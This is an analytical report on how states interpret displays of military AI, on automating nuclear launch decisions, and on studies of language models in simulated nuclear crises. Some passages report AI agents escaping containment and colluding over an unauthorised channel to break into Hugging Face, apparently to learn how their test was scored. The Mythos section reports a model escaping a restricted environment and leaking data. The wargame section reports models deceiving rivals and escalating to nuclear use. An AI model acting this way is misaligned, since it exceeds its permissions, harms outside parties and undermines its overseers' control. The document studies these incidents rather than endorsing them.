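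In public, American officials talked mainly about how China had announced the test and said little about what the missile could do. At a disarmament conference in Geneva in August, a State Department official said that China had not warned every country that might be affected, and had given those it did warn "only two hours' notice at best". *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reports that the United States and 40 other countries signed a statement committing themselves to give advance notice of such launches. A Chinese diplomat answered that Beijing had given notice and acted responsibly. The Australian prime minister called the test provocative, and his counterpart in the Solomon Islands said it was not something a friend does. These statements do not show how American planners privately judged the submarine force. Their judgment would depend on whether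 they had tracked the submarine to its launch position, and they would be unlikely to disclose whether they had.

No display of military AI has been as clear as a missile test. The closest equivalents may be two American announcements from August 2023. US Pacific Command began to talk about turning the Taiwan Strait into a "Hellscape" for an invading fleet, and the Pentagon unveiled Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems quickly. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, compares the official Chinese reaction with what Chinese specialists wrote. A defence ministry spokesman said advocates of the idea should prepare to burn in hell, and the armed forces' main media outlet called the United States a paper tiger. But many Chinese military experts respected the basic idea of using large numbers of cheap drones.

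Those experts also suggested counters, including laser weapons on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. Some suspected that Washington wanted to provoke China into expensive reactions, the use of disclosure that Mahnken describes. Easton concludes that the Chinese authorities find the plans disquieting but are probably not convinced that the plans have succeeded. That would be a poor result for Washington, because in the example above a state that reveals a weapon gains only if its rival becomes more cautious. China's leaders may remain unimpressed while its engineers work on countermeasures such as lasers.

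Using AI in war is more convincing evidence of capability than a plan to use it. In March 2026 a journalist asked China's Ministry of National Defense about reports that American forces had relied heavily on AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry replied, in a statement headed *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to the future shown in *The Terminator*. It also said China opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance".

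Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, an Asia Society newsletter on the Chinese armed forces, found a marked rise in Chinese military writing about AI at around the same time. The writers treated AI as a core part of future operations that would help commanders decide faster than an enemy. Morris and colleagues call Beijing's criticism hypocritical and think the fighting in Iran probably increased China's interest in AI. But the Chinese military writings also warn that repeated errors could destroy commanders' trust in their systems, so Beijing's public concern about human control could be sincere even if its military keeps buying more AI.

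Washington has justified its own projects in a similar way. Earlier that month, reports said the Pentagon was discussing AI tools that would search Chinese power grids and other networks for weaknesses. They quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's position, who called this a response to what was coming out of China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) that the United States had long been the main source of instability in cyberspace.

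### AlphaGo as a military demonstration

Chinese officers studied the Go matches played by AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, more closely than any other display of AI at the time. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) puts that match's live audience in China at more than 280 million. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, a year later, censors banned websites from streaming the match live. Kania (2017) suggests in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the political sensitivity of Google, whose services China blocks, may explain the ban.

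The company had shown that software could master a game with fixed rules and all the pieces in view, conditions that don't hold in war. Chinese strategists still drew broad conclusions from the match. Kania reports that the armed forces held high-level seminars on it and regarded it as proof that AI could help commanders make decisions. Some writers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which fighting would move too fast for people to follow and keeping them in control would become a handicap.

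They also treated the program as an American national achievement, although no American official had presented it as one. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 dissertation by the political scientist W. Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers saw private firms' abilities "as an extension of state capabilities". Whenever an American AI company announces later results, it may believe it is addressing customers and investors, but foreign officers will treat the results as information about the US government.

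In July 2017 China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. AlphaGo more likely sped up an existing effort than started one, since Kania notes that China had already issued several national plans involving AI and that its companies were advancing quickly. Many writers have called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, but the comparison probably overstates the match's influence. The published essays and seminars show what officers were willing to argue in front of colleagues, but what the country's top leaders concluded in private is unknown.

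### Mythos and old encryption

According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic announced that it would not release the preview version of Mythos to the general public and said that the security community faced a very difficult period. It gave a limited version to firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft for defensive work. In testing, the model had escaped a restricted environment and leaked information to the internet. Claude models are not officially available in China, so Chinese analysts had to rely largely on the company's account and on people who had access.

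Beijing's public response took months to reach the top of the security apparatus. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen cited what the models could do and did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, had given a similar warning in June that advanced models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but attacks have not risen in proportion.

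Mythos is unusual in that some reporting covers officials' private views. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* summarises accounts from unnamed people who said officials in Beijing worried that such models would be used to attack the Chinese economy. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, describes the same concern and says Beijing was preparing options such as sanctions in case Washington acted first. These accounts appeared shortly before a planned summit between the two presidents, when officials had reasons to look either worried or ready to retaliate. They fit Chen's article well, but their sources are anonymous.

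China appears to be moving towards more secrecy. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July Chinese officials met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the companies' models. Such limits would be hard to reconcile with Chen's article, which criticised "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an international public good. If China restricts its best models, American officials will have to guess at Chinese progress, as Chinese officials now guess at Mythos's capabilities.

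The *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published a full-page article on general AI and war in January 2025. *PLA Daily translation* (2026) argues that American analysts have neglected such material, and that Washington risks escalating needlessly if it exaggerates China's ambitions and being caught off guard if it underestimates them.

A public dispute between a company and its government does little to make foreign observers see the two as separate. After the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the military use of Anthropic's models, the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* found Chinese commentators concluding that governments will increasingly use state power to bring AI into military operations. The dispute might instead have shown Chinese readers that an American company could refuse its government.

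Google DeepMind's announcement of November 2026 shows how little outsiders may learn about official reactions. Its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption, within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one concerned protections on digital signatures and the other the breaking of many keys at once. American standards had already required federal agencies to stop using keys of this length for signatures by the end of 2013, so careful users had abandoned the system, and a replacement existed. The announcement gave away little of military value and helped people who had been slow to upgrade.

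An intelligence agency might still ask what the same agents could do against newer systems, and whether the company had told its government about anything it did not publish. There is no public evidence of how the US, Chinese or Russian governments read the findings. Their silence is hard to interpret, because an agency would have said nothing whether it was alarmed or indifferent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

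One alarming display of AI capability in 2026 was unplanned. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

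An accident is in one respect better evidence of capability than a planned demonstration, because those responsible had good reason to want to avoid it. The break-in showed that AI agents could coordinate on a large scale against a real target, and that a leading American company had failed to contain them. A foreign government could read the coordination as a sign of American power and the failure of containment as a sign of American carelessness.

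OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", a term for an event that reveals a danger before it causes a catastrophe. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state government therefore treated the event as a safety failure by one company.

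How Beijing read the break-in is much less clear. In mid-September China's internet regulator issued a new version of its AI governance framework. It concentrates on autonomous agents and robots, and Martin reports that it names "loss of control" as a core risk. Chinese officials do not appear to have said that the break-in influenced the framework, though the timing would fit. There is no public evidence of what they thought of the break-in privately. The framework is guidance and has no legal force of its own.

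Hugging Face is based in New York, so no government had to wonder whether a foreign power had attacked it. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated American AI systems inside a Chinese network. OpenAI could truthfully have explained that its agents were trying to find out how a test was marked, but Chinese officials who regard American companies as an arm of the state might well have rejected that explanation. During a crisis over Taiwan, the same accident could have looked like preparation for war.

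### Whether a scare would bring restraint

Some people who want AI development to slow down hope that a frightening event will persuade governments to act before a worse one. There is some precedent for this. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. Sputnik had the opposite effect, leading the United States to spend far more on missiles, science and space.

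During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments were both in danger, and each knew that the other was. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans saw a rival's success and wanted to match it. Chinese officers saw AlphaGo in much the same way as Americans had seen Sputnik, and Mythos was largely the same kind of event. An AI system that escaped its owner's control and did serious damage might have an effect closer to that of the missile crisis.

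Even then, fear would help only if both governments felt it. In the earlier racing game, with the dangers of racing included in the payoffs, a government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability r can expect 3r from holding back and 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r, from racing. Holding back is better only when r is above 50 per cent. A scare that makes leaders take those dangers seriously can therefore make restraint possible, but each government must also think it more likely than not that the scare will make the other hold back. An accident that one side hides, or that the other side dismisses as foreign incompetence, will not produce that confidence.

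Public statements since the break-in have done little to build it. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and also urged the United States to limit China's progress. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry rejected his call. China Military Online, an official military website, ran a headline summarizing the ministry's position that spreading stories about an AI threat is in nobody's interest. Beijing can therefore read an American warning about AI as another argument for keeping China behind.

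The response also depends on the kind of harm. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, the obvious response is to buy better AI for defence, and Anthropic has presented the restricted release of Mythos as serving that purpose. After a successful military use, other armed forces want the same tools. If a rival government is behind the attack, the public will be angry at that government rather than at the technology. A small accident may lead to lawsuits and new rules for one company, but if small accidents continue for a long time, people may learn to put up with them.

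None of the displays described here is known to have led a rival government to slow its own AI development. The cases are few, and none killed people on a large scale or threatened both powers at once. They do suggest that officials who learn of a dangerous new capability first ask who has it and how far behind their own country is. So far, the evidence better supports the fear that displays speed up the race than the hope that they lead to restraint, although that hope depends on a type of event that has not yet happened and that nobody could safely arrange.

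## Does automating nuclear launch make threats more believable?

If a leader hands the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine, rivals may believe a threat that no sensible person would carry out. A government might therefore display such a system to show rivals that it can no longer stop a launch. The nearest real precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, but it had a different purpose and the Soviet Union kept it secret.

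### What the Soviet system did

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a nuclear strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear grew as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how the Soviet command system dealt with the danger. In peacetime, Soviet missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. If warning sensors reported an attack, the leaders could send a preliminary command, which opened the communication channels but launched nothing. This command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch, provided it could confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that the country's leaders and the main military command post were gone.

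Perimeter would then have carried the order. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) explained that special rockets would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting launch codes directly to the missiles, so local crews would have no part in the launch. In a Soviet test on 13 November 1984, a signal from one of these rockets launched a missile 40 minutes after the rocket itself was fired. American intelligence tracked both, but the test seemed ordinary.

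Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed officials on both sides for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon. General Varfolomei Korobushin, once a senior officer in the missile forces, said that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the system without anyone pushing a button. He added that it was switched off and that officers would activate it only in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it "was never realized".

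The documents that Podvig cites support Surikov. They describe a proposal from the 1980s to switch on a fully automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about it. Too few leaders supported the proposal, and the system never ran in that mode. Someone in the reserve post would still have had to judge the situation.

Surikov did not say why Akhromeev refused, but other Soviet choices suggest a reason. The designers of the command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Soviet leaders also wanted the option of not responding to a single nuclear explosion, because it might be an accident, and sensors that detected the explosion could not have shown whether it was deliberate.

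Two of Perimeter's builders later said it was meant to restrain their own side. In a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, one of them says the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But the system restrains leaders only if they trust it. Surikov said well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively.

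Perimeter may still be in service. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said it was working and had been improved, according to a translation in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. He warned that by the time it was needed, Russia would have few missiles left to launch.

### The proposal for an American version

The United States prepared for the same danger by relying on people. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

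Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that people may soon be too slow to respond to a nuclear attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. They considered three remedies: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first if intelligence indicates a coming attack, and American missiles placed close enough to rivals to give them equally little warning. They found drawbacks in all three and suggested AI as a fourth.

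*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) describes how an automated launch system might work. Soon after an election, the president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and remind the president of the chosen response that best fit it. In automatic mode, the system would order that response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch, much as in the plan that Soviet leaders turned down.

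The main difference from Perimeter is that its reserve post had to wait for nuclear explosions, while the American system could respond to incoming weapons before any had landed, so a false alarm could start a war.

Lowther and McGiffin would guard against this by giving each task to several programs of different design. The system would act only if they all agreed, and otherwise a person would step in. Suppose each of three programs wrongly reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on one day in a billion. But if they all use the same satellite data, one misleading reflection could cause all three to report an attack, and they could be wrong together on close to one day in 1,000. The programs would therefore need separate sources, such as the radars that the United States already uses to check its satellites' warnings.

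Requiring all three programs to agree also makes the system less likely to recognise a real attack. If each program recognises one 99 per cent of the time, all three will do so only 97 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the decision goes back to a person with only a few minutes to make it, which is the problem the system was supposed to solve.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the new weapons do not shorten warning times as much as the proposal assumes. Russia's Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, which gives leaders more time. The Poseidon torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities, not a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched near the American coast do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades.

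O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the information available in a nuclear crisis. An enemy would feed false data to American sensors beforehand and destroy many of them once fighting began, so the system might be unable to verify its data. He does want AI to help intelligence analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage base and unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over.

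For launch orders, he prefers cheaper measures, such as more mobile command posts or sealed letters like those Britain gives its submarine commanders. These seem enough to ensure that an attacker who killed the president would still face retaliation. They would not save land-based missiles that the president had no time to launch, but a country with submarines at sea can retaliate without those missiles.

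### Handing over a decision nobody would make

A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is fairly easy to believe, whether or not launch is automated. A nuclear threat in support of an invasion is harder to believe, which is the problem brinkmanship was meant to solve. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation could make this second kind of threat more believable.

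They compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, if the other driver still has time to swerve. Leaders have other ways to tie their hands, such as public threats or giving launch authority to junior officers, but someone still has to decide to launch. A program would follow its instructions even if the result were suicidal.

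Schelling's roulette wheel creates a small daily risk of war for as long as a dispute lasts. The automated threat instead creates a large risk, but in principle only if the rival crosses the line.

Sceptics of nuclear blackmail think it usually fails. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. No government is known to have backed nuclear blackmail with an automated launch system, so Schwartz and Horowitz had to use experiments.

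### Three experiments on a Russian threat

All three experiments used a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, the decision to launch stays with Putin. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his order.

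The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public, each of whom read only one version of the threat. Those who read about the automated system put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also less willing for NATO to cross it, with 20 per cent strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing the line, depending on the version. Britain has promised to defend Estonia, and some participants probably thought Putin was bluffing.

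Schwartz and Horowitz expected the automated threat to make people more afraid of Russia and more supportive of military spending and of keeping British nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of the three. Fear of Russia was already high in both groups, which left little room for it to rise.

The second experiment, in February 2024, used about 1,060 members of the public. It left out the first experiment's statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might let a person override it. Participants again found the automated threat more credible. It also seemed to make them less willing to cross the line, but this effect was not statistically significant. The two experiments' results may differ by chance, or people may be less inclined to back down when they think someone could still stop the launch.

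In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament took part in the third experiment. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Support for crossing the line was about nine points lower, or about ten MPs, when the threat was automated. But the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases.

| Experiment | Did automation raise the expected chance of nuclear use? | Did it reduce support for crossing the line? |
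|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | No significant effect |
| 117 MPs | No, about 39% either way | Yes, by about 9 points |

### Why MPs might back down from a threat they believe no more

The theory was that automation would make threats more credible, and that people would therefore back down. The MPs did become more willing to back down, but they didn't find the threat more credible, so something else must explain their answers.

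Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Suppose an MP is confident that the chance of nuclear use is 39 per cent when Putin decides, but thinks it is equally likely to be 8 or 70 per cent when the system is automated. The average is 39 per cent in both cases, so an MP who cared only about the average would treat the threats alike. An MP who wanted to avoid the possible 70 per cent chance would back down from the automated threat.

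The other suggestion is that an MP may find it easier to tell voters that Britain gave way to an unprecedented doomsday machine than to an ordinary threat. If so, automation could help an aggressor by giving the other side an excuse to back down.

The experiment did not establish whether either explanation is right. The design could also have influenced the answers, because MPs who read both versions could see what had changed and might have felt pressure to respond to it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in defence of this method, and such pressure should also have affected the estimates of nuclear use. With only 117 people, chance could explain some of the difference between the two results.

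A different problem is that, in the first experiment, automation also added over 13 points to the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. A government deciding whether to back down should consider how much safer that would make it. Suppose that, with Putin in control, people see a 40 per cent chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line and a 20 per cent chance if it does not, so backing down reduces the danger by 20 points. Automation raises the two figures to about 52 and 33 per cent, so backing down now reduces the danger by only 19 points.

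On this reasoning, the automated system made the world seem more dangerous without giving NATO a better reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident could itself encourage people to back down. That makes sense if people expect Putin to switch the system off once he has what he wants. If he leaves it on to protect his conquest, NATO has given up Estonia and still faces the risk of an accident. Unlike the public, the MPs did not think the automated system was significantly more likely to cause an accident.

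All three experiments measure how people respond to a hypothetical threat. In a real crisis, ministers would have military advice, pressure from allies and days of argument, and might find it much harder to abandon Estonia than a survey suggests. The results also come from a single country. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026).

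### Proving that the machine is on

Participants in the experiments read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to decide whether to believe Putin's claim that it was on. If people thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the system existed, and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, the 12.3-point increase in the first experiment would shrink to about three points.

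A rival cannot see a launch program the way a driver in a game of chicken can see the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state is very unlikely to share its source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if the state did share it, the code would show how a program responds to certain signals, but not whether anyone had connected that program to real missiles or whether a general could disconnect it.

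A public test could show that the equipment works, but not that the system was on during a later crisis or that nobody could turn it off. Rivals know that any sensible leader would want a secret way to stop the launch.

The best evidence might come from the rival's own spies, as in the experiments. An intercepted order or an informant inside the programme would be more convincing than a speech, unless the information was leaked deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect people to find a claim of automation more plausible if it comes from a leader who is losing a war or an autocrat who distrusts his own army. A leader who bluffs publicly risks his reputation if someone exposes him. But if automation helps to coerce rivals, leaders have a reason to claim they have it without taking the risk of building it.

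Schwartz and Horowitz think a rival might consider backing down if it sees a reasonable chance that an automated launch system is real. Advances in AI have made such a system technically believable, but doubts about whether a leader would give up control are harder to remove.

An automated threat may cover few kinds of attack, even if everyone believes it. A program needs an exact trigger, and the one in the experiments was the use of missiles or strike aircraft. NATO might instead have sent tanks and artillery, which would not have set it off. A wider trigger would cover those too, but more exercises and false alarms would also set it off. A human leader can leave the threshold vague and decide later whether a particular move meets it.

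### If both sides have one

In a game of chicken, the drivers crash if both throw out their steering wheels before either notices what the other has done. Two sides could make the same mistake by automating incompatible threats. For example, Russia's system could be set to launch if NATO attacked Russian forces in Estonia, and NATO's to launch if those forces were still there on a certain date. Each side would have a reason to announce its system before the other committed itself, and therefore to rush development and testing.

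Automated retaliation would be dangerous even without such threats. Suppose each side's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake on any day of a crisis. Over 30 days, one system has about a 3 per cent chance of starting a war, and two have about a 6 per cent chance. If one launched by mistake, the other would detect a real attack and respond as designed, whereas human leaders might recognise a single missile as an accident and wait.

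The danger depends heavily on what triggers a launch. If both sides had systems like Perimeter, a stray missile that landed in open country would leave the victim's leaders alive and in contact with their forces, so the reserve post would have no authority to act. Each side would also gain less from trying to kill the other's leaders in a surprise attack. But RAND treats a false indication of attack from Russia's Dead Hand as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear war could begin.

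One side's interest in automation can encourage the other's, even if neither has built anything. In a chapter of RUSI's *The 2021 UK PONI Papers* (2021), Lydia Wachs examined 50 Russian military articles and official statements on AI from 2017 to 2021. Most supported human control, especially of nuclear weapons. But an article in the Russian defence ministry's leading journal cited the proposal for an American Dead Hand as evidence that some American experts disagreed. Several Russian writers concluded from American work on military AI that machines would probably have to replace people eventually, at least in conventional war.

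The automation that two rivals could most safely have at the same time is also the least useful for coercion. A system that waits until nuclear weapons have exploded and its country's leaders are dead cannot protect an army that has just invaded Estonia. To protect that army, the system would have to respond to a conventional attack while those leaders were still alive and able to change their minds.

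## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers study how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, respond to a nuclear crisis by inventing one and asking the models what they would do. They do this because the models, unlike an automated launch system, do not follow a rule fixed in advance. The researchers do not want the models to make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use them for planning and analysis, and their output could shape what a leader reads before deciding.

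The first widely cited experiments used models that are now far out of date. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had each of five models run eight imaginary nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack. All five escalated at the start, even when no nation had attacked another, and later escalation often came in sudden jumps. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of actions for a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and at most about 0.2 per cent for the four models that had. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared models with human experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. They report that models and experts agreed on about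 half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or simply list the team's actions.

### Payne's crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in much longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 warheads and a far larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

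On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly signaled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait and react.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options and were given only descriptions of them. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, and 11 applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten involved nuclear weapons, from announcing that their use was under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres.

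Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side did so in every game. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threats against cities | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
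| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both by accident |

These figures may overstate how often the models decided to use nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action ranked at or above a single tactical strike, including two that only threaten to destroy cities. The counts also include at least some actions that the game's accident rule made more severe than the model had chosen.

The models made about 650 decisions and never chose any of the eight concessions. If they had chosen at random, they would have conceded about 175 times. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the most accommodating option they chose was the return to starting positions, which they picked 45 times.

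Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. When one side took an action at any nuclear level, the other de-escalated on the next turn 25 per cent of the time. For actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, the rate was 14 or 18 per cent (Payne gives conflicting figures).

Payne also describes skilful deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels they went beyond its signals 60 to 70 per cent of the time. However, by his account of the procedure, each model saw its rival's signal only on the following turn, alongside the action the rival had taken. If so, a false signal arrived too late to mislead the rival about that action. Sending a signal also carried no penalty or risk, so the game shows little about the costly signals that governments rely on.

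### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six attempts without a deadline and in all eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

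In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for rights to mine rare-earth minerals. The side with more territory after turn 15 would win everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It reasoned that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Claude had predicted another conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

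This is how a player that cares only about winning should behave. A player that is behind on the last turn will lose if it holds back, so any move that might win is better. Claude also had no turn left in which to retaliate. A real government that used a nuclear weapon to win a mining dispute would still face its enemy's response.

GPT-5.2's earlier restraint is therefore harder to explain than its later aggression. Payne suspects that the restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers and tend to reward less harmful ones. He cannot check this from outside OpenAI, though how the raw GPT-4 behaved in Rivera and colleagues' experiment fits the idea. On his account, the training sets a high threshold for escalation, but a deadline can push the model past it.

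The games with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, they were told that defeat would destroy their regime and that they had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The mining scenario is the best evidence that deadlines matter, because nobody's survival was at stake, but GPT-5.2 played it only twice against other models.

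Full nuclear war happened three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that urged players to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule meant to imitate accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher, and only that model knew the change was accidental.

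In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below full war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Under this rule, choosing the final warning carries at least a 5 per cent chance of starting a full war. The risk grows with repeated use of nuclear-level actions. If each has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, five of them carry a 41 per cent chance of at least one.

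### What the scoring rewards

The game's scoring rule helps explain why no model made concessions. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, and the shift grew with the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore lose territory unless its rival conceded at least as much.

The rule also rewarded the first use of nuclear weapons. Until one side had reached tactical nuclear use, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not include civilian deaths. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see how territory changed from turn to turn.

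The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the scoring cannot explain all of their behavior. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory. Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns.

A response in War on the Rocks argues that the results are weak evidence of how nuclear crises between humans would unfold and better evidence of how language models behave in games. That seems right about the percentages, which depend heavily on the game's rules. But the effect of deadlines also matters outside the game, because a developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have concluded that it was reluctant to escalate.

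### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the countries involved and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

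In one escalation scenario, an enemy has used conventional weapons to destroy half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model has to recommend one of five courses:

- no escalation;
- a threat of conventional force;
- the use of conventional force;
- a threat of nuclear force;
- the use of nuclear force.

When the scenario had China attacking the United States, Gemini recommended threatening a nuclear strike. Its reasons were that carrying one out would be disproportionate and that weaker responses might not stop the attacks.

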